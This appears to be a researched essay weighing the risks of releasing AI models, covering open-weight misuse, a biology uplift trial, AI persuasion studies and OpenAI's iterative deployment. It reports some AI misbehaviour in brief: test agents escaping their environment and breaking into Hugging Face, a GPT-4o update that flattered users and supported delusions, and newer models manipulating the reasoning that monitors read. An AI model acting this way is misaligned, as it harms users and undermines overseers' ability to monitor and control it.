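Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. If fraudsters steal $100 million a year with existing tools and would steal $130 million after a release, the marginal risk is $30 million a year. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing it. The steps are meant to separate new dangers from old ones. For example, a model that repeats biological facts anyone can find on Wikipedia does not create a new danger.

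The table below follows their assessment of sexual images altered or generated without the consent of the person shown. The models involved are image generators rather than language models, but publishing the weights has the same consequences for both.

| Step | Altered sexual images, as of February 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of public figures and of people they know |
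| 2. Existing risk | People have long used Photoshop for this, and later face-swapping programs. One bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020 |
| 3. Existing defences | Online platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across platforms. The older software is already too widespread to suppress |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Users can adapt an open model to depict one particular person, and people without skills can then use the adapted version. Closed models have limits that their developers can enforce |
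| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop their spread. Authorities and platforms can still act against versions made for this purpose and against the images themselves |
| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | New laws may achieve little where people share images anonymously or in encrypted chats |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case, and they cited several incidents with real victims. The 100,000 images came from an older tool, so they are part of the existing risk in step 2 rather than the added risk. To measure the marginal risk, researchers would have to estimate how many images people would have made with the older tools alone.

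The same six steps gave no clear result for fraud. Criminals already wrote convincing phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, and email filters stop many of them whether a person or a program wrote them. The study of AI-written phishing that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed had not taken such defences into account. They checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete by these steps. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, so the size of the risk remains an open question.

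Developers can also misuse the concept. Suppose five models are released one after another, and each raises the rate of a certain crime by 10%. Every developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but together the five have raised the rate by 61%. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

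### Attacks on computer systems

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this purpose. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

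Evidence from 2026 makes that assumption doubtful. When Firefox's programmers repair a flaw, the repair can appear in the public code before users receive the update. In October, *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reported that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developing such attacks used to take scarce experts much longer. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which Anthropic cites, attackers took a month or more after publication to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

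Criminals are using open models as well. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This is evidence of misuse but not of its marginal risk, because the hackers might have attacked the same organisations with other tools. Epoch's experiment is better evidence of a change, since few people could have done the work in it for $1,000 before.

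### The biology trial

Biological attacks are too rare for researchers to measure their risk by counting cases, but researchers can measure whether a language model helps beginners with the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

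The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial was closer to a test of a model without safeguards than to a test of an ordinary chatbot.

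Language models made no significant difference to the main result. Four participants who had them (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The model users did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8% against 55.3%, but the gap could be due to chance. They also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks, they estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

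So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

The participants' experience helps explain why the effect was not larger. The models often suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and beginners did not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that they were missing something.

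These results are for models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Open models should have reached the level of the tested models in late 2025 or early 2026, given their general lag behind closed models (described below). The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much downloadable models could help a beginner about a year ago, but it is weak evidence about today's best closed models.

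### Persuasion

Fraud and political manipulation depend on changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI against human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

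| Persuader | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

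In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign would therefore have to keep talking to the same people, but a fraudster only needs a victim to stay persuaded long enough to make a bank transfer.

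Criminals may gain more from AI's lower cost than from its greater skill at persuasion. A criminal group could always hire people to persuade others, but it had to pay them for every hour, whereas a program can hold thousands of conversations at once. People's willingness to talk limits its reach. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted about policy for a median of 14 minutes, and few people would give that much time to an unsolicited message from a stranger. Safeguards are also hard to design, because an honest appeal for donations and a fraudulent one can use the same words.

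### How far open models trail closed ones

Restricting a closed model keeps a capability from attackers only until an open model has it. Estimates of how long open models take to catch up vary with the date and the skills tested.

| Estimate | Skills tested | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 10 |
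| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 |

The general gap between open and closed models in May was eight points on Epoch AI's index of model capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that tests with published questions understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. If so, a measured gap of four months could really be nearly eight.

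An average lag is also a poor guide to how long open models will take to match an unusually large advance. AISI recorded some of its biggest jumps in attack skills in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its estimate does not predict when open models will match them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at attacks than the strongest closed American models. A later open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was also far behind in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

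If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview, which launched on 7 April, would have appeared between early August and early November. GLM-5.3 came out in August and led the open models on Epoch's measure of attack skills in October. Epoch put its lag at six to seven months. If Epoch counted from the August release, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restriction has therefore probably lasted longer than the average lag suggested, but only by months.

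The lag also limits what a developer gains by restricting its weaker models. If a free chatbot is less capable than the best open model, a skilled attacker loses almost nothing when the chatbot refuses to help. The refusal still stops people who lack the hardware or knowledge to run an open model, and that probably includes most people who try something harmful on impulse.

### The case for wide access

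Supporters of open models argue that restrictions deprive defenders of tools they need. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face had no access to closed models that were capable enough. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more.

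Wide access also lets outsiders examine a model. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need its weights, and AISI says that some of its safety research depends on them. Companies regularly retire their closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Safeguards in closed models can also prevent legitimate research, such as studies of how abusive language spreads. Kapoor and colleagues add that to answer some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, researchers also need its training data, which most developers of open models keep secret.

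The argument about power is that a few companies should not decide what everyone's software may produce. Anyone can adapt an open model to another language or to other values, while users of a closed model have to accept its developer's choices. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if all campaigns could buy the same persuasive AI, its supplier could favor some of them by choosing which positions the model can be used to promote. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, raises a similar concern about governments, which could interfere with access to information more easily if they had only a few central services to control.

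Supporters also question the motives behind the warnings. Closed developers lose customers to open models, so they profit if governments restrict open models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute makes this point in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, though he thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere. A commercial motive is a good reason to want independent evidence, and AISI and CAISI now supply some on attack skills. Companies that sell services around open models also have an interest in the outcome.

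### Harms that favour the attacker

Opponents reply that equal access helps attackers more than defenders. In The Next Web's article, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. An attacker also needs only one flaw, while the hospital has to protect against all of them.

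How much this matters depends on the harm. The case for openness is strongest in software, because its makers can use a model to find a flaw, repair it once and send the repair to every user. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one example, the repairs to Firefox under Project Glasswing. These repairs also show that defenders can benefit without open weights if the developer chooses to give them access. Hugging Face's experience shows what happens to defenders without that access.

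For other harms, a defender gains little or nothing from having the same model. A woman whose classmates circulate a fake sexual image of her cannot undo the damage with an image generator. Even a quickly designed vaccine against a new virus takes months to test, produce and distribute. Honest campaigners may become more persuasive, but that does not return a fraud victim's savings. In such cases, harm increases as more attackers and defenders use the model, and protection has to come from other measures, such as stricter control of laboratory materials or faster removal of images.

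A developer that wrongly keeps its weights private delays their benefits but can still publish them later, whereas it cannot withdraw weights it has already published. This favours caution with the most dangerous abilities, but not with open models in general, because most of their uses have nothing to do with viruses or attacks.

Some Chinese developers now try to limit the attack skills they make freely available. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced these skills in their newest models before release, while Alibaba kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private. The changes followed a draft Chinese export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Such a ban cannot withdraw models already in circulation. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Two months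 later, Epoch reported that the model could build the Firefox attacks.

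## What developers and society learn after a release

People often discover what a model can do only after its release, as they did with GLM-5.3. OpenAI has used this to argue for frequent releases, on the grounds that testers cannot foresee every use of a model and that people and institutions need experience with AI before they can adapt to it.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI made an early version of this argument when it launched the GPT-3 API in 2020. Because it is hard to predict what people will do with a model, the company considered it safer to control access and broaden it over time than to publish weights it could not take back.

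OpenAI's February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI generally smarter than humans. It argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody can plan for it in the abstract. Developers who gain experience with weaker systems can avoid having only "one shot to get it right" with a very powerful one. A gradual transition also lets people see the benefits and harms for themselves, adjust the economy and pass laws while the stakes are still fairly low.

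OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published two years later, makes the argument depend on how AI improves. OpenAI now expects each system to be somewhat more useful than the last, so that it can learn from the current one how to make the next one safe. In that case, it concludes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI instead went from toys to world-changing systems in a single leap, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. The company also admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might release it only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

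### The developer's loop and society's loop

As people use a model, its developer learns of problems through complaints and monitoring. The company then looks for the cause, fixes the model and applies the lesson to the next release. It can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, within hours, and restore an older version in about a day. Retraining a model or writing a new policy can take months.

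Like developers, society adapts in response to experience with a released model, but far more people are involved. Individuals change their habits, for example by checking a chatbot's answers. Schools and professions agree on norms, legislators pass laws, and security experts build technical defences. This usually takes longer than it does for developers because no single organisation controls the whole process.

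The delay matters because the harm continues until the response takes effect:

harm before the response = harm per day × (days until someone notices + days until the response works)

OpenAI's two best-documented faults lasted about 17 months and about five days. If both did the same harm per day, the longer one would have done about 100 times as much damage.

### Misuse of GPT-3

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers the first 21 months of the GPT-3 API. The company had worried most about influence operations, covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Outside researchers shared this concern. CSET tested GPT-3 on disinformation tasks and found it most useful for extreme content, with more mixed results on longer articles. People in past campaigns had written long misleading texts by hand, so OpenAI limited how much GPT-3 could write at once.

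OpenAI then caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected, or not expected to be common. Some produced spam for dubious medical products, and others used the model to act out racist fantasies. A trial with a few customers showed that the length limit had little effect on rule violations. OpenAI came to believe that short, misleading posts might be the greater danger.

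OpenAI found that academic safety tests often didn't match the misuse it saw after release, partly because some tests used multiple-choice questions while customers used the model to write. It used what it learned to build programs that recognise hate speech, harassment and other banned content, and filtered the training data for later models with them.

OpenAI kept a waiting list for its GPT-3 API for 17 months. By the time it dropped the list, it had added a free content filter and was monitoring customers' applications for misuse, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). OpenAI said it had become more confident that it could detect misuse and respond. It admitted that the lack of a clear policy on some misuse had slowed its response.

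The evidence that spam was common is stronger than the evidence that influence operations were uncommon. Spam is repetitive and easy to spot, whereas a government campaign is designed to look like ordinary use. OpenAI also published no counts for the different kinds of misuse. The company discovered the weakness of its length limit in a small trial, so learning that did not require a general release.

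### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

By 2025 OpenAI could react much faster. On 24 April it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

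The update combined several changes that had looked good individually. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably pushed the model toward agreeing with users.

| Check before the release | Result | Why OpenAI still missed the problem |
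|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Generally good | None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The trial measured approval, which flattery can raise |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model was "slightly off" | OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users |

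OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday and monitored the model over the weekend. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) summarised complaints that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. On Tuesday, Altman announced that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The rollback for free users was therefore complete about five days after the rollout began.

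The episode partly supports OpenAI's argument. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have missed the problem too, because it would have measured the same approval that had distorted the training. The public release brought in people who read the answers critically and objected to them. But some expert testers had already sensed a problem, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while. OpenAI could have written a test for sycophancy before the launch, as it decided to do afterwards, without exposing hundreds of millions of people to the problem.

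OpenAI also promised to block future launches over a model's bad behaviour even when test scores look good, and to let volunteers try some versions early. Outsiders must rely largely on the company's own account because it holds the test results.

OpenAI was much slower to respond to a more gradual change, the growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice. In the same post, 29 months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI wrote that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work but would now become a larger part of that work. Part of the delay is understandable, because OpenAI had seen less of this use a year earlier. But emotional dependence also develops over months, and nobody is alerted to it by a sudden change in the product.

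A company can also learn from use without a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI says it then paused access and added new tests and monitoring. It presents this experience as support for iterative deployment, but the experience supports longer internal trials at least as well.

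### How society adapts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm. Developers and governments can change what models can do or who gets them. Society can also adapt by reducing the harm from capabilities people already have. Bernardi and colleagues argue, as Toner does, that adaptation matters more as models get cheaper to build. By one estimate, training GPT-3 in 2020 required at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

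Bernardi and colleagues describe three kinds of adaptation. The table shows how each would apply if a criminal used a model to write emails that trick a weapons maker's employees into revealing secret files.

| Adaptation | Purpose | What the weapons maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or more costly | Keep employees' names and contact details private |
| Defence | Prevent the use from succeeding | Train employees to recognise such emails, and let very few people open secret files |
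| Remedy | Limit the damage if it succeeds | Store false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot trust stolen files |

To manage a risk, society has to identify it, find possible responses, carry them out and check whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this resilience. A release can reveal a risk, but people still have to agree on a response, and someone needs the money and authority to carry it out. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

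### Schools' changing rules

Some schools quickly made rules about ChatGPT, but not all of those rules lasted. New York City's public schools blocked it on their networks and devices in January 2023, about five weeks after its launch, and reversed the decision in May. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger system than the one the schools had blocked. UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities that spring and found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI.

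Detection software, an early defence against AI-written homework, worked poorly. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it in July because it was too inaccurate. In the company's own tests, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of texts by people. If a chatbot wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, a detector with those rates would flag 52 of them and 72 essays that students wrote themselves. United Nations University's *The Great AI Release*, an opinion essay, warns that students at poorly funded schools may face penalties from detection systems while missing out on AI tutoring.

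Schools changed their policies at least once before anyone had enough evidence about learning to tell them which kind of chatbot to allow. The Turkish trial, in which an ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores and a tutoring version did not, appeared only in 2024.

### From a visible harm to a law

Legislators usually take longer to respond than schools. Fake sexual images were already a visible problem in 2020, when one bot had produced over 100,000 of them. Bernardi and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of similar harm from open models. Some American states acted early, but the federal Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, became law only in May 2025. It gave online platforms another year to set up a removal procedure.

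California acted faster on companion chatbots. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and California's rules took effect about 14 months later, in January 2026. Lawmakers probably find it easier to legislate in response to a case with a known victim and a named company than a harm spread over thousands of anonymous accounts.

Governments can act within days if they already have the power. The United States placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 about three days after its release. Officials had reportedly raised no objections when Anthropic told them about the planned release (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*), so they seem to have changed their minds because of what they learned afterwards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then warned OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 without approval from more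 agencies. But companies cannot plan for such orders as they can for a law.

| Response | Counted from | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Claude Fable 5 | Its release | About 3 days |
| Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update for free users | Start of the rollout | 5 days |
| New York schools' block on ChatGPT | ChatGPT's launch | About 5 weeks |
| End of that block | ChatGPT's launch | About 6 months |
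| California's rules for companion chatbots | The Florida lawsuit | About 14 months |
| End of the GPT-3 waiting list | Opening of the API | 17 months |
| Federal law on fake sexual images | The 100,000 images of 2020 | About 5 years |

New models arrive faster than most of these responses. OpenAI's list of releases and its earlier announcements show new GPT-6 models on 3, 22 and 29 September, 26 October and 17 November 2026, an average of 19 days apart. At that pace, the company would release more than 20 models in the 14 months that California's rules took. But several of the autumn releases were cheaper versions of an existing model, so not every release gave society something new to respond to.

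### When learning from releases works

Experience with one model protects people from harm by the next only under four conditions. The models have to be similar enough for the lesson to apply. Someone has to notice the harm and trace it to the model. The damage has to be limited or reversible, because the first victims suffer it before anyone can learn from it. Developers and institutions also need time to respond before another model changes the problem. The table gives a rough judgement of how well five problems meet these conditions.

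| Problem | Small step from the previous model? | Visible harm? | Reversible damage? | Time to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Yes | Within days | Mostly | Yes |
| Spam written with GPT-3 | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Usually | Only over months | Partly | Rarely |
| Attacks on software with AI help | Not always | Often only after a break-in | Not if data is stolen | Sometimes |
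| A biological attack with AI help | Unknown | Perhaps too late | No | Probably not |

Even in the best case, a release is only mostly reversible. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, but it could not undo a decision someone made on the flattering version's advice. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that a developer can experiment more boldly with a closed model because it has better options if something goes wrong.

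Releasing a model is a good way to learn about faults that cause many small, visible problems, but not about rare catastrophes. A developer can correct an irritating chatbot after users complain, but it needs other methods, such as controlled tests or trials with a few vetted experts, to find out whether a model could help start an epidemic.

### Alexander's call to wait between releases

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that a gradual transition is better but denies that OpenAI is pursuing one. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his Astral Codex Ten response to the 2023 post, he says that under real gradualism a company would release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release another. Instead, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and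 it was about to release GPT-4. Alexander thought society had not even partly adapted to any of them.

He also inferred why a company might not wait, though he had not asked OpenAI. Careful developers may want to save their lead for later, because two extra years studying dangerous models would be worth more than two years studying today's. Fast research now may use up the easy improvements, so later progress would depend on computing power, which grows slowly and is hard to hide. A frightening but limited accident might also happen earlier, giving the world more time to respond before AI becomes extremely dangerous.

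Alexander doubts all of this. Rivals had matched OpenAI's models within months, so OpenAI had no lasting lead to save. Safety researchers told him they already had more than enough to study. The plan also works only if companies later put safety before profit and governments respond sensibly to the accident.

In its post, OpenAI accepts that slowing down may be important to give society time to adapt. It promises to change its release plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifts, but does not say what would count as such a shift. Thezvi considers this the decisive point, because iterative deployment is useful only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop.

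OpenAI has taken years to act on some of its other promises. In February 2023, it wrote that companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin evaluating its models and safeguards from inside the company. Outsiders had tested some of its models before, but this closer scrutiny was announced almost four years after the 2023 statement.

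Alexander's standard is too strict to follow literally. Schools and courts are still adapting to ChatGPT after four years, and a company that waited for them to finish would have left the market to its rivals. A weaker version is more practical. Before each release, the developer could list the main things it expects to learn from people's use of the model, and hold back the next large advance until it has learned them. The developer might find out within a week whether a model flatters people, but would need at least a school term to find out how it affects students.

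### Systems that differ too much

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that OpenAI's releases are similar enough to learn from. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Trager thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's future systems, however, could differ significantly from its past releases. Trager also found it strange that the company wanted to rely less on theory, since it makes sense to use every available tool.

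OpenAI partly concedes this by calling earlier lessons "not definitive." Its chief scientist has since gone further. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects advances in the next few years to be at least as large as recent ones if development continues on its current path. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

Pachocki also gives an example of a safeguard that weakens from one model generation to the next. OpenAI monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for signs of bad intentions. This monitoring is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without written reasoning and are better at manipulating what they write. A company that learned to trust it with earlier models could therefore miss a problem in a later one.

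Frequent releases can still bring large jumps in capability. GPT-6 Astra came only a few months after GPT-5.6 but reached a new level of skill in cyberattacks. OpenAI restricted that skill, consistent with its 2025 statement that some models may need limited access, but the restrictions also reduce what the company can learn from ordinary use.

### The dispute over GPT-2's history

In its 2025 post, OpenAI used the staged release of GPT-2 as an example of its old approach, which treated weak systems with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who took part in that release and later led the company's policy research, objected that the release was an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of this depended on the belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap.

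Brundage was defending his own work, but the sequence of GPT-2 releases supports his description. He was more concerned that if OpenAI's staff remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, anyone who wants to delay a model may have to present overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Thezvi adds that the fears look silly only in hindsight, and that releasing the model in stages let OpenAI test them while it could still stop. But OpenAI could only partly stop, because the small versions were already public.

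OpenAI appears to have softened the passage slightly. Thezvi quoted a version in which the company "didn't release the model", while OpenAI's page now reads "initially didn't release the model". The claim about excessive caution remains. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune, which published Nolan's article.

### Users as test subjects

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry would be allowed to do this. The United Nations University essay calls the release of generative AI one of the largest uncontrolled social experiments in history. It argues that developers should have prioritized scientific uses and expanded public access in phases, but accepts that competition and open models made it impractical to restrict access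 completely.

In a medical trial, researchers explain the risks, ask each participant for consent and submit their plan to an ethics board. OpenAI didn't announce the flattering GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so users had no way to refuse it. The company has since promised to explain even small updates, and it plans voluntary early trials. In *Sora update #1*, Altman was open about the trial and error involved in OpenAI's video generator Sora, telling users to expect "some missteps" and promising to try to fix them very quickly.

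The comparison with medicine has limits, because software companies routinely change their products without asking, and people can stop using a chatbot they dislike. Asking only users for consent would also leave out everyone else the release affects. A teacher has to mark essays written by ChatGPT whether or not she has an account, and a woman in a fake sexual image agreed neither to the image nor to the release of the tool that made it.

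When everyone gets a model at once, researchers also have no comparison group, so they cannot easily tell what effects it had. OpenAI could learn more from the same number of people if it first gave a new version to randomly chosen volunteers and measured how it affected their learning, sleep or friendships, as well as whether they liked it. Such a trial would delay the general release by weeks or months.

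## When holding a model back helps and when it harms

A trial with randomly chosen volunteers delays the general release by weeks. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whether the company can find the harm without a general release and whether the harm would stop once the company withdrew the model. A simple two-period calculation shows how much each condition matters.

### Releasing now or waiting for a test

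Suppose a product brings a benefit b in each period that people use it. With probability p it is harmful and also causes a loss H in each period. A company that releases it now finds out during the first period which kind it is, and withdraws it if it is harmful:

value of releasing now = b − pH + (1 − p)b

The company could instead spend the first period on a test that detects a harmful product with probability q, and release the product in the second period if it passes:

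value of waiting = (1 − p)b + p(1 − q)(b − H)

The last term covers harmful products that pass the test. With b = 10, H = 50, p = 0.2 and q = 0.8, the results are:

releasing now = 10 − 10 + 8 = 8

waiting = 8 − 1.6 = 6.4

Releasing is better here, even though a harmful product would do five times as much damage as a beneficial one would do good. In the first period, the expected harm and benefit cancel out, and afterwards the company knows whether to continue. Even with a perfect test, waiting would only be as good as releasing.

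The result reverses if the loss continues after the withdrawal. Releasing now then adds another loss of pH = 10 in the second period, so its value falls from 8 to −2, while waiting is still worth 6.4. Waiting is better if more than 16% of the loss continues. The calculation leaves out everything after the second period, but later losses would mostly count against releasing now, because the test catches four out of five harmful products before anyone uses them.

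The first formula also assumes that people always notice the harm within one period. If they notice it only with probability s, and withdrawing the model stops the harm, releasing is worth 8 × s in this example and waiting is worth 8 × q. Releasing is then better only if use exposes the harm more reliably than the test does.

The flattering GPT-4o update resembled the case in which releasing a model is better than holding it back. OpenAI's checks missed the problem, users noticed it within days, and restoring the old version ended most of the harm. Holding a model back is better when the result can't be reversed, as with stolen files, published weights or a man-made epidemic. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is hard to deal with either way. It develops over months, so both a short test and a short period of use could miss it, and it may persist after the product changes.

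Tests for the most serious harms can be weak. The biology trial with beginners had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With q = 0.36, waiting would be worth 2.9 in the example, which is still much better than −2. A weak test therefore isn't a good reason to release a product whose damage would last, though it is a reason to improve the test.

### Learning from time or from use

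Economists have analyzed this choice in more detail and given opposite advice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) recommend adopting technologies such as generative AI slowly. Acemoglu also signed the March 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No discernible pause followed, according to an article in Business & Finance.

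In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more sectors should adopt the technology over time.

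In a numerical example, they assume a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If it is dangerous, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the yearly damage is one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40.

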